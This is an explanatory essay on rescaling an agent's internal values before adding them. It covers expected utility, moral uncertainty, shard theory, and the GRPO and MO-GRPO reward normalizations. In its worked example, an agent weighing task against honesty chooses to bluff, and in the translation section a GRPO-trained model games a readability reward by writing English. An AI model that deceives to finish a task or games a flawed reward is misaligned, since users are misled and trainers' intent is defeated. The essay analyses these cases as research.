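# Normalizing the scales of an agent's internal values before adding them

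## What is being added up, and why does its scale matter?

Normalizing utility functions means choosing a scale for each one before adding them together. This choice arises for any agent that cares about more than one thing. A person may want to finish a piece of work and also be honest about how it is going, and an AI system may come out of training with several such tendencies. In a common model, each of these *internal values* has its own utility function, which gives every option a number for how good it is by that value alone. The agent adds up the numbers for each option and takes the option with the highest total.

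Utility has no natural unit. Someone adding metres to feet can first convert one into the other, but no such conversion exists between the units of two utility functions, so the total depends on how large the numbers in each function happen to be. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to compare utility between people, and philosophers did when they asked how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Most of the rules for setting scales come from those two literatures. It is unclear whether any of them suits values that an agent has learned, since those values may or may not have a scale of their own.

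### What the numbers mean

The simplest kind of utility function records only a ranking. If an agent prefers C to B and B to A, any three numbers that rise from A to C will do. Such numbers can't usefully be averaged, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives an even chance of two prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record a ranking, the 5 could just as well be 10, which would raise the second average to 5 and make the second gamble look better.

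Preferences between gambles supply the missing information. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is then three times as large as the one from Bangkok to Cardiff. That ratio is a fact about the traveller, because a different ratio would imply different choices between lotteries.

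The 0 and the 1 were a free choice. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have to get 4, and the new function is the old one multiplied by 4 with 1 added. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences between gambles, so does

u′ = k·u + m, for any positive k and any m.

This change is a *positive affine transformation*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that when preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms (among them that the agent can compare any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle), there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this function as "unique up to positive affine transformation". So preferences over lotteries determine the relative sizes of the utility gaps between options, but not the zero point or the unit.

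Two travellers may rank the three cities alike and both be indifferent at a chance of 3/4, even if one thinks the cities range from terrible to wonderful and the other thinks they range only from bad to quite bad. They would make the same choices between lotteries, and their utility functions would be identical once both were scaled to run from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that utility functions allow no meaningful comparison between people without further assumptions. Comparing two utility functions within one agent also requires further assumptions.

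### An example with two values

Take an agent with two internal values, getting its task done and being honest. It has five options:

| Option | Task | Honesty | Total if r = 1 | Total if r = 10 | Total if r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: tell all and let the task fail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| *b*: disclose part and do most of it | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13 | 18 |
| *c*: bluff and finish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
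| *d*: follow the usual routine | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| *e*: confess and wreck the work | −8 | 1 | −7 | 2 | 12 |

Here r is the *exchange rate*, the number of task units that one unit of honesty counts for. The raw sum adds the two columns with r = 1, and *c*, the bluff, scores highest.

Each utility column can be read in terms of gambles. By the task value alone, partial disclosure is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of bluffing and finishing and a 20% chance of telling all. By the honesty value alone, it is as good as a fair coin toss between the same two outcomes. Comparisons like these use only one column at a time, so none of them determines how 8 units of task value compare with half a unit of honesty value.

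Adding 100 to every number in the honesty column raises every total by 100. The gaps between the totals stay the same, so the agent still bluffs. This holds for any constant and any set of options, so the zero points of the functions never affect the choice. Multiplying a column can change the choice. If the original honesty column is multiplied by 5, so that it runs from 0 to 5, the totals for *a*, *b* and *c* become 5, 10.5 and 10, and the agent now discloses part of the truth. The honesty function still represents the same preferences as before, including all preferences between gambles.

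With an exchange rate of r, the totals are r for *a*, 8 + 0.5r for *b*, 10 for *c*, 7 for *d* and r − 8 for *e*. Bluffing beats partial disclosure when 10 > 8 + 0.5r, or r < 4. Partial disclosure beats telling all when 8 + 0.5r > r, or r < 16. So the agent chooses *c* for r below 4, *b* for r between 4 and 16, and *a* for r above 16, with ties at 4 and 16.

Options *d* and *e* never win. Bluffing is as honest as the usual routine and gets 3 more units of task done; telling all is as honest as confessing and wrecking the work, and costs 8 units less. Comparisons like these need no exchange rate, because one option is at least as good as the other by both values. (The two losing options still matter for what follows, since several rules set the scale by looking at the whole list of options, losers included.)

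With two values, then, every normalization rule amounts to a choice of r, and one can judge a rule partly by which option it leads the agent to take. Adding the raw numbers is also a choice of r. It sets r to 1, only because someone wrote the honesty numbers on a scale from 0 to 1.

Giving honesty a larger *weight* does not solve the problem, because a weight has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale. Write the total as w₁ × task + w₂ × honesty. The choice depends only on the ratio w₂/w₁, which is r again. Suppose two designers both decide that honesty should count double, and both set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The first records honesty from 0 to 1, so r is 2 and the agent bluffs. The second records it from 0 to 100, so a unit on the original scale now counts for 200 units of task, and the agent tells all. The same weights lead to opposite behavior because multiplying a function by some factor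 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that factor. This is true of equal weights too. The same problem arises with more than two values, where the number of exchange rates to set is one fewer than the number of values, since multiplying everything by the same factor changes nothing.

### The same gap between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right still has to act. The most widely suggested policy is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one theory. The person multiplies this by her *credence* in the theory, her degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the results:

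expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choiceworthiness of the option according to theory i).

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord illustrate the difficulty of comparing wrongs across moral theories with an act that halves average wellbeing but quadruples the population. The act is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person, but failing to do it is wrong under total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum of wellbeing. The difficulty is deciding which wrong is worse.

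The unit used to measure value can reverse a decision. In an invented example, an action would turn a population of one billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each into one of four billion with a wellbeing of 5 each. Average wellbeing would fall by 5 and total wellbeing would rise by 10 billion. An agent has a credence of one half in a theory that values the average and one half in a theory that values the total. If she counts total wellbeing in billions, the sum is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, and she should go ahead. If she counts it in trillions, the gain is 0.01 and the sum is about −2.5, so she should not, even though her moral theories and credences are the same.

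MacAskill and colleagues note that only differences in choiceworthiness have to be comparable across theories. Absolute levels don't matter, just as the 100 extra points of honesty didn't. In the moral case, credence is a weight with its own meaning, since it reflects how convincing the person finds a theory, so only the scale is left to choose. In the sum of task and honesty, nothing outside the sum fixes the weights in this way, so weight and scale can't be separated.

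Some philosophers think the comparison can rarely or never be made. John Broome, for example, holds that most theories of value have incomparable units, so expected value can rarely help with uncertainty about value. Those who hold this view have generally treated it as a strong reason to give up maximizing expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and his co-authors instead look for rules that place theories on a common scale by some statistical property, such as the range or variance of each theory's choiceworthiness. They regard comparing utility between people as a ["formally analogous"] problem and intend their arguments to apply to both. In a footnote, they suggest "more speculatively" that the same rules might help a government decide on development programmes that raise wellbeing but damage the environment, which is close to the case of a single agent with several values.

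### Values inside one agent

Theorists can stipulate that a moral theory comes with a choiceworthiness function. In AI alignment research, the best-known account of values formed through experience or training is *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. It starts from learned influences on decisions rather than from utility functions. According to the short summary in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), human values are "shards", influences on decision-making that reinforcement has formed and that certain contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led up to this, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke, become stronger and more general. This forms a friendship shard, which inclines the person to spend time with the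 friend when the friend is nearby.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope divided human values into two parts. One is a bias toward thinking of some plans rather than others. For example, someone thinking about how to get a person's mother out of a burning building imagines the fire brigade rescuing her, not an explosion throwing her body clear, though that would also get her out. The other part is a set of preferences that rank plans and outcomes once the person is considering them.

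A utility function resembles the second part more than the first, but only loosely. It assigns a number to every option in every context, while a shard may be inactive most of the time. If the honesty shard in the example were active only when someone asked a direct question, r would be zero the rest of the time and the agent would bluff. A utility function also represents preferences between gambles, but an inclination to seek out a friend need not determine how large a risk of missing the friend is worth taking. Addition is a further hypothesis, because the theory as Pope and Turner presented it has no definite rule for combining several active shards into one decision. Modeling shards as utility functions that an agent adds up is therefore an assumption that may be a good approximation for some agents and a poor one for others.

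*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a more formal model, which treats a neural network as a group of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which for a language model are the possible next words or word pieces. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The model defines the network's utility for an outcome as a weighted sum of these logarithms, with weights that add up to one. The softmax function then turns the network's utilities back into probabilities.

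This model fixes the scale of a subagent's utilities by equating utility with log-probability. If a subagent gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its utilities for them differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Doubling the utilities would change the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, which would make it a different subagent. Lee and colleagues defend equating the two by pointing out that language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training text. That is a reasonable basis for a model of prediction, but a weaker one for deciding how much a network's tendency to be honest should count against its tendency to finish the job. For a reader who does not accept the equation, the scale is still arbitrary.

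### Rewards during training

Experiments with normalization in machine learning mostly concern rewards, which differ from internal values. A *reward* is a number that a training procedure assigns to something the agent did. After training, what the agent cares about may differ from what the reward measured. The procedure uses rewards to adjust the agent's *policy*, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines in the usual way as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

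How strongly training reinforces an output depends on its *advantage*, meaning how much better it scored than some baseline. A widely used method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the model's own attempts. The model samples a group of G responses to the same question, and each response gets a reward R. The advantage of response j, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the formula, is

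Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R₁, …, R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁, …, R_G).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the five options in the example were five sampled responses, with the raw sum of task and honesty as the reward. The rewards would be 1, 8.5, 10, 7 and −7, with a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 7.0. The advantages of *a* to *e* would be −0.42, 0.66, 0.87, 0.44 and −1.56. Training would most strongly discourage *e*, confessing and wrecking the work, and most strongly encourage *c*, the bluff.

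Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor multiplying it, so two rewards that differ only in these ways produce the same advantages. Some later methods, including Dr. GRPO and the one used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division to reduce a bias that depends on how difficult a question is. Without the division, multiplying the reward by ten also multiplies the advantages by ten.

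Neither version sets r, the exchange rate between two rewards. Liu and colleagues report that the usual practice with several rewards is to add them first and then apply the formula to the sum. By then r is already fixed. In the example r is 1, and dividing all five totals by 7.0 still leaves the bluff with the highest total. Changing r requires rescaling the task reward and the honesty reward separately before adding them.

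## How can one value with large numbers dominate the sum?

Suppose the designer of the agent in the earlier example had recorded honesty in thousandths. For options *a* to *e*, the honesty values would be 1000, 500, 0, 0 and 1000 instead of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1. The totals would be 1000, 508, 10, 7 and 992, so the agent would tell all (*a*), whereas with the original values it bluffed (*c*). Its preferences haven't changed, but the task value now affects the ranking only between equally honest options, such as *a* and *e*.

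The new numbers have this effect because they are far apart, not because they are large. The agent would still bluff if we added the same constant, even a million, to every number in the original column.

A value affects a choice only if its score differs between the available options. If the agent could only bluff or follow the usual routine, both options would score 0 on honesty, and the task value would decide between them even if honesty were measured in thousandths to make its numbers larger. The same value can therefore dominate one decision and have no effect on the next.

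### Measuring influence on the total

The *covariance* of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. It is the average, over all the options, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units.

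Let the total be T = X₁ + … + X_K, where Xᵢ is the column for value i, including any weight. The covariance of one column with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each part, so

Cov(Xᵢ, T) = Var(Xᵢ) + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), summing over every j other than i.

With σᵢ for the standard deviation of Xᵢ and σ for that of the total, this gives

Corr(Xᵢ, T) = (σᵢ² + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)) / (σᵢ × σ).

If the columns are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. For two such columns with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √(1 + 25), or about 5.10, so their correlations with the total are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98. With this fivefold difference in spread, the total follows the wider column almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. The columns' means don't affect these correlations.

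In the example, the two values also pull against each other. Their correlation across the five options is about −0.84, which leads to the following results:

| Honesty runs from 0 to | Agent's choice | Correlation of task with total | Correlation of honesty with total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c*: bluff | 0.999 | −0.82 |
| 5 | *b*: disclose part | 0.97 | −0.69 |
| 1000 | *a*: tell all | −0.84 | above 0.999 |

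In the first row, more honest options tend to have lower totals. In the last row, options that are better for the task do.

In the middle row, honesty has changed the choice from bluffing to partial disclosure, yet its correlation with the total is still clearly negative. This can happen because the correlation takes in all five options, including the disastrous *e*, when only the top-ranked option determines the choice. Correlation therefore describes a value's influence on the whole ranking better than its influence on a single choice.

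People who build public rankings have the same difficulty. An index such as the Human Development Index is a weighted average of several scores, and readers tend to take the weights as a statement of how important each score is. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, the squared correlation with the total is 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. By this measure, publications are seven times as important as teaching. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the smaller figure, and so a ratio of 49 to 1. This seems to be a slip, since for uncorrelated scores the squares have to add up to 1.)

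Even if the dean rescales the scores to have equal variance, one kind of imbalance might remain. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlations with the total are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. Two values that usually favor the same options can therefore outweigh a third, even if all three have the same spread. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices and found that the weights hardly ever matched the scores' measured importance. In most cases, correlations between the scores meant that no set of weights could produce the importance the developers had stated.

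### Rewards with unequal spread

GRPO, the training method described earlier, standardizes the sum of the rewards. Standardizing doesn't change correlations, so the formula above also gives the correlation between each reward and the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved this for very large groups of responses and concluded that GRPO tends to optimize rewards with high variance and neglect the rest. They also simulated two rewards with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The advantages closely followed the reward with the larger standard deviation, and the other reward had a negligible effect.

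Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ (Rᵢ − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ).

Each term now has a standard deviation of 1. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. More generally, the correlation is (1 + Zᵢ)/√(K + Y), where Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Z₁ to Z_K. Multiplying one reward by a positive number no longer changes any advantage, whereas under GRPO it can reverse which of two responses has the higher advantage.

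Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a *bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. There were 50 arms, each with a fixed quality μ drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and three rewards:

- R₁ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- R₂ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of R₁.
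- R₃ was μ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, were slow to learn to raise R₂ and R₃, or never learned to. MO-GRPO raised all three and found a better policy sooner.

On average, the three rewards equal μ, 0.9μ and μ, so the same arm is best for all of them and their aims don't compete. R₁ has by far the largest spread, but most of it is noise. If the program picks all arms equally often, differences in quality account for about 1% of the variance of R₁ and 99% of the variance of R₃. They account for about 9% of the variance of the raw sum, but about 84% if each reward is standardized before adding. This probably explains why MO-GRPO learned faster: it gave more influence to the rewards that carried more information about the arms. A reward can therefore have a large spread because it is measured poorly, even when little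 is at stake.

The rewards did compete in the translation tests. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy (a score called BLEURT) and one for how easy the Japanese is to read (jReadability). Neither reward had much larger numbers than the other. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy on four kinds of text was between 0.62 and 0.67, and average readability was between 0.43 and 0.74. But the standard deviation of readability was two to three and a half times as large. The results for Llama were:

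| Llama, English to Japanese | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model that compared the translations and was not used in training. GRPO greatly improved readability but made accuracy worse, and the judge chose its translations less often than the original ones. MO-GRPO slightly improved both scores.

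Llama eventually learned to score well on readability without writing Japanese at all. One test prompt asked for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology and working from home. The GRPO-trained model wrote a simplified sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model wrote somewhat clumsy Japanese, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The raw sums are 1.56 and 1.09, so the English sentence gets the higher total reward under GRPO. The Japanese sentence would get the higher total only if accuracy were weighted about five times as heavily as readability.

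Unequal spread was only part of the problem. The readability score was also flawed, because it was meant for Japanese but gave 0.99 to English. Tests with Chinese help separate the two problems. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's translations were not in Chinese. This rose to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward, the figures dropped to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. The win rates against the starting model were then 71.5% and 74.0%, so normalization made only a small difference once the reward was corrected.

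The harm also varied between models. Sarashina, another small model, became less accurate under GRPO, but the judge still preferred its new translations 66% of the time. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss of accuracy. A reward with a large spread usually has the most influence on training, but whether this does damage depends on what the model can do to raise that reward.

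Giving rewards equal influence has a drawback when they are strongly opposed. For two rewards with a correlation of ρ, the MO-GRPO formula simplifies to √((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = −0.9, this is only 0.22, so each reward is only weakly correlated with the advantage. This cancellation may explain the results of a third test, on following instructions. One reward was a general quality score that tends to favor long answers, and the other favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left them at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues think it is best to stay close to the starting model in such a case. But someone who cared mainly about quality would prefer GRPO's result, and the scores don't establish which reward deserves priority.

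### A tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes

An improbable moral theory can dominate the sum if its numbers are large enough, even after they are multiplied by the agent's credence in the theory. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* includes an invented theory called exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies the average utility of a population by two to the power of its size. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits. A credence of one in a trillion removes only about twelve of those digits, so the theory still determines nearly every choice about population size.

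*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example closer to ordinary morality. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has a credence of 0.0001% in a near-absolutist view, on which one must not lie unless this brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to put the two views on one scale is to assume that saving a life has the same value on both. A lie is then as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives on the near-absolutist view. Multiplying this by a credence of one in a million gives an expected loss of 10⁹⁴ lives. So she shouldn't lie to save a billion lives, or any number below about 10⁹⁴, even though she is almost certain that lying would be right. MacAskill and his co-authors call this conclusion perverse.

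The conclusion depends on where the two views are assumed to agree. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a similar case with an absolute ban on lying, and note that the theories could instead agree on how bad a lie is. Suppose utilitarianism counts the lie as being as bad as losing a hundredth of a life. If the near-absolutist view also counts it as 0.01, then a life has a value of only 10⁻¹⁰² on that view, and she should lie to save even one person. Both theories still rank all options and gambles as they did before. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it is more plausible that the theories agree on the value of a life, but they aren't certain.

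In the same way, giving an internal value a weight of one in a million doesn't guarantee that its influence will be small.

### When more is at stake for one value

One objection to rescaling is that some theories have higher stakes than others and should have more influence for that reason. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher who has written on moral uncertainty, points out that fairness applies to people, so nobody wrongs a theory by letting it lose. If a situation matters little according to one theory and enormously according to another, the calculation should reflect that difference.

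Everyday choices support the objection. People wear seat belts even though a crash on any one trip is unlikely, because the belt matters so much if they crash. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives a moral example, in which a lottery winner can donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory that values donating at 1000 and helping her family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. The expected values are 424 for donating and 40 for helping her family, so she should donate, even though she thinks helping her family is probably better. This seems sensible if the numbers are right. Makins notes that the same feature of the formula lets the near-absolutist view override utilitarianism.

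Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalization removes both effects together. Baker imagines someone who splits her credence evenly between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, she should devote far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and cocktails. But normalizing the two views gives them equal influence over what she does.

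The reply to this objection depends on what normalization is for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* allows that if there are facts about how much is at stake according to each theory, equal influence may have nothing to do with them, though its authors disagree on this point. It describes two other uses for normalization. Someone might accept the true comparison but deliberately reduce the influence of high-stakes theories, as a society might limit the influence of one person with extraordinarily strong preferences. Or there may be no true comparison, and normalization supplies a scale that makes a decision possible. *Moral Uncertainty* relies on the second case. If no fact determines how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that one of them has higher stakes in general, so the objection doesn't apply.

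This reply works where it applies, but it probably doesn't apply to Baker's example, because anyone who feels sure that more is at stake for Singer than for Dudeism already thinks the two views can be roughly compared. The disagreement is largely about how often these comparisons can be trusted. They seem most reliable when two views use the same concepts, and least reliable when the only evidence is that one view's numbers are larger.

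Even when the stakes of different moral theories are compared correctly, a theory with a tiny credence can dominate the sum if its stakes are high enough. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that the same problem arises from uncertainty about ordinary facts, where a minute chance of an astronomical payoff can decide what to do, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral theories too. Baker doubts this. A person can plausibly claim to know that a mugger who promises her astronomical rewards is lying, and so ignore the offer, but it is much harder to claim to know that every moral theory with very high stakes is false.

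Makins proposes adding up how much the agent would want an option if each theory were true, rather than how much value each theory gives the option. These are all strengths of one person's desires, so they share a scale. A high-stakes theory can still dominate, but only for someone who would care that much if it were true, and Makins sees little wrong with this dominance in that case. The proposal assumes that people can compare the strength of their desires under different suppositions, which some decision theorists deny.

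For internal values, this suggests looking in the agent itself for evidence of the exchange rate. If honesty overrides everything else because a designer chose to measure it in thousandths, that is a fault, since nothing about the agent supports that unit. Domination is also a fault when the spread is mostly noise, as in the bandit test, or when a score rewards the wrong thing, as in the translation tests.

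Now suppose that in many other decisions the agent has given up 20 units of task value to gain one unit of honesty, but would not give up more. This puts r at about 20. The agent in the example should then tell all, even though the task fails completely. Honesty should dominate the sum here, and shrinking the honesty column to give the task more influence would misrepresent what the agent cares about. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own method, writing that equal weighting can be a problem when one objective should have priority, such as safety over style.

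## What happens if every value is given the same range?

One way to remove the effect of arbitrary units is to make the gap between the best and worst option the same for every value. *Range normalization* replaces each utility function u with

u′ = (u − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest utilities that u gives to any option. The worst option then scores 0 and the best scores 1.

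In the earlier example, task runs from −8 to 10, a range of 18, and honesty runs from 0 to 1, a range of 1. The normalized values are:

| Option | Task | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: tell all and let the task fail | 0.44 | 1 | 1.44 |
| *b*: disclose part and do most of it | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| *c*: bluff and finish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *d*: follow the usual routine | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| *e*: confess and wreck the work | 0 | 1 | 1 |

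The agent tells all, because a unit of honesty now counts for 18 units of task. That makes r 18, a little above the 16 at which telling all overtakes partial disclosure. Recording honesty in thousandths would make no difference, because the formula would divide the larger numbers by a range of 1000.

The result depends heavily on *e*, the worst option for the task, even though the agent would not choose it at any exchange rate. The lower *e* scores, the wider the task range, and the less each point of task score counts after normalizing. If *e* scored −5 instead of −8, the task range and r would both be 15, and the agent would choose partial disclosure, which gets more of the task done.

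As with the traveller's cities, a utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is also a probability. Partial disclosure scores 0.89 on task, so by that value it is as good as an 89% chance of *c*, the best option, and an 11% chance of *e*, the worst. Range normalization treats an extra percentage point in the chance of a value's best option as equally important for every value. The agent must therefore be indifferent between *c* and *e*, since each is the best option by one value and the worst by the other. Anyone who thinks that bluffing and finishing is clearly better or clearly worse than confessing and wrecking the work has to reject range normalization for these two values.

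### The zero-one rule for comparing people

Economists use the same method, which they call the *zero-one rule*, to compare utility between people. Its supporters have usually defended it as fair. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the rule to Isbell in 1959 and argues, without any premise about fairness, that it is the one correct way to compare utility if utility only represents preferences.

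The argument starts from the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which she gets what she prefers. Utility then measures only how high her situation stands in her own ranking. If two people are at the bottom of their rankings, neither has got anything she prefers, so neither can be worse off than the other. A second argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Jill is at the bottom of her ranking and comes to have exactly the same preferences as Ira, who is at the bottom of his, without any change in her welfare. They are now equally well off, and because her welfare didn't change, they were equally well off before. By similar reasoning, people at the top of their rankings are equally well off, and preferences between gambles determine the positions in between.

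For Hausman, a person's ranking includes everything she has conceived of, not only the options she has now. Hausman accepts the odd consequence that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off than people who aren't.

Hausman used the rule mainly to attack the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Weintraub (1996), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out Hausman's argument in three premises: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a conception of welfare is untenable if it allows no ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the first premise fails, and that the third would also undermine other plausible conceptions of what is good for people.

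In *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, Rossi (2006) objects that people with the same utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 may still care to very different degrees, as the two travellers did. Rossi also discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomato soup repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to the chowder. They agree to have the chowder. If their rankings contained only the two soups, the zero-one rule would give each soup a total of 1, a tie. Hausman's wider rankings might break the tie in Adam's favor, but that would depend on what else each child had imagined.

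The disagreement is about whether a preference has a strength apart from its place in a person's ranking. If it does, Adam can dislike tomato soup more strongly than Eve likes it, whatever their rankings contain. Hausman replies that such a claim brings in something other than preference satisfaction. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* denies that the zero-one rule is the only option, since other statistics, such as the variance, also yield comparisons. But Hausman could still say that those comparisons don't fit the idea of welfare as preference satisfaction.

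### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

Another defense of equal ranges starts from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as do those of a planner who decides for everyone. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. *Relative utilitarianism* sets them by scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 and giving everyone the same weight.

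Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. One of Arrow's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that the social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Relative utilitarianism violates this axiom, as *e*'s effect on the choice between *a* and *b* showed. The paper's opening passage explains the conflict. If the evidence for how strongly people prefer one option to another comes from their preferences, it must include how they compare both options with others.

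Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version of the proof. They look at how the planner trades one person's chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst against another person's chance. Their axioms are roughly these:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does the planner.
- *Separability*: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on the preferences of those two. The planner can't give someone extra weight because her preferences differ from everyone else's.
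- *Invariance*: the rate doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Together these imply that every rate of exchange is 1, so equal ranges count equally. Dhillon and Mertens use a weak monotonicity axiom and a continuity condition instead of Börgers and Choo's separability. Without continuity, Dhillon and Mertens's other axioms would let a person's weight depend on how many people share her preferences.

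Invariance is the axiom that most clearly favors the range over other measures of spread. Suppose the agent had a sixth option that was, by both values, as good as a coin toss between *a* and *c*. If both values changed so that it was as good as a 90% chance of *c* and a 10% chance of *a*, the best and worst options would stay the same, so r would remain 18. But the standard deviations would change, so a rule based on them would move r from about 14.9 to 14.7. Someone who sees no harm in that small shift has little reason to accept the axiom.

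Börgers and Choo prove their theorem only for cases with at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover an agent with two values and five options. They present their axioms as a possible description of how a planner chooses, and leave aside whether a planner should choose that way.

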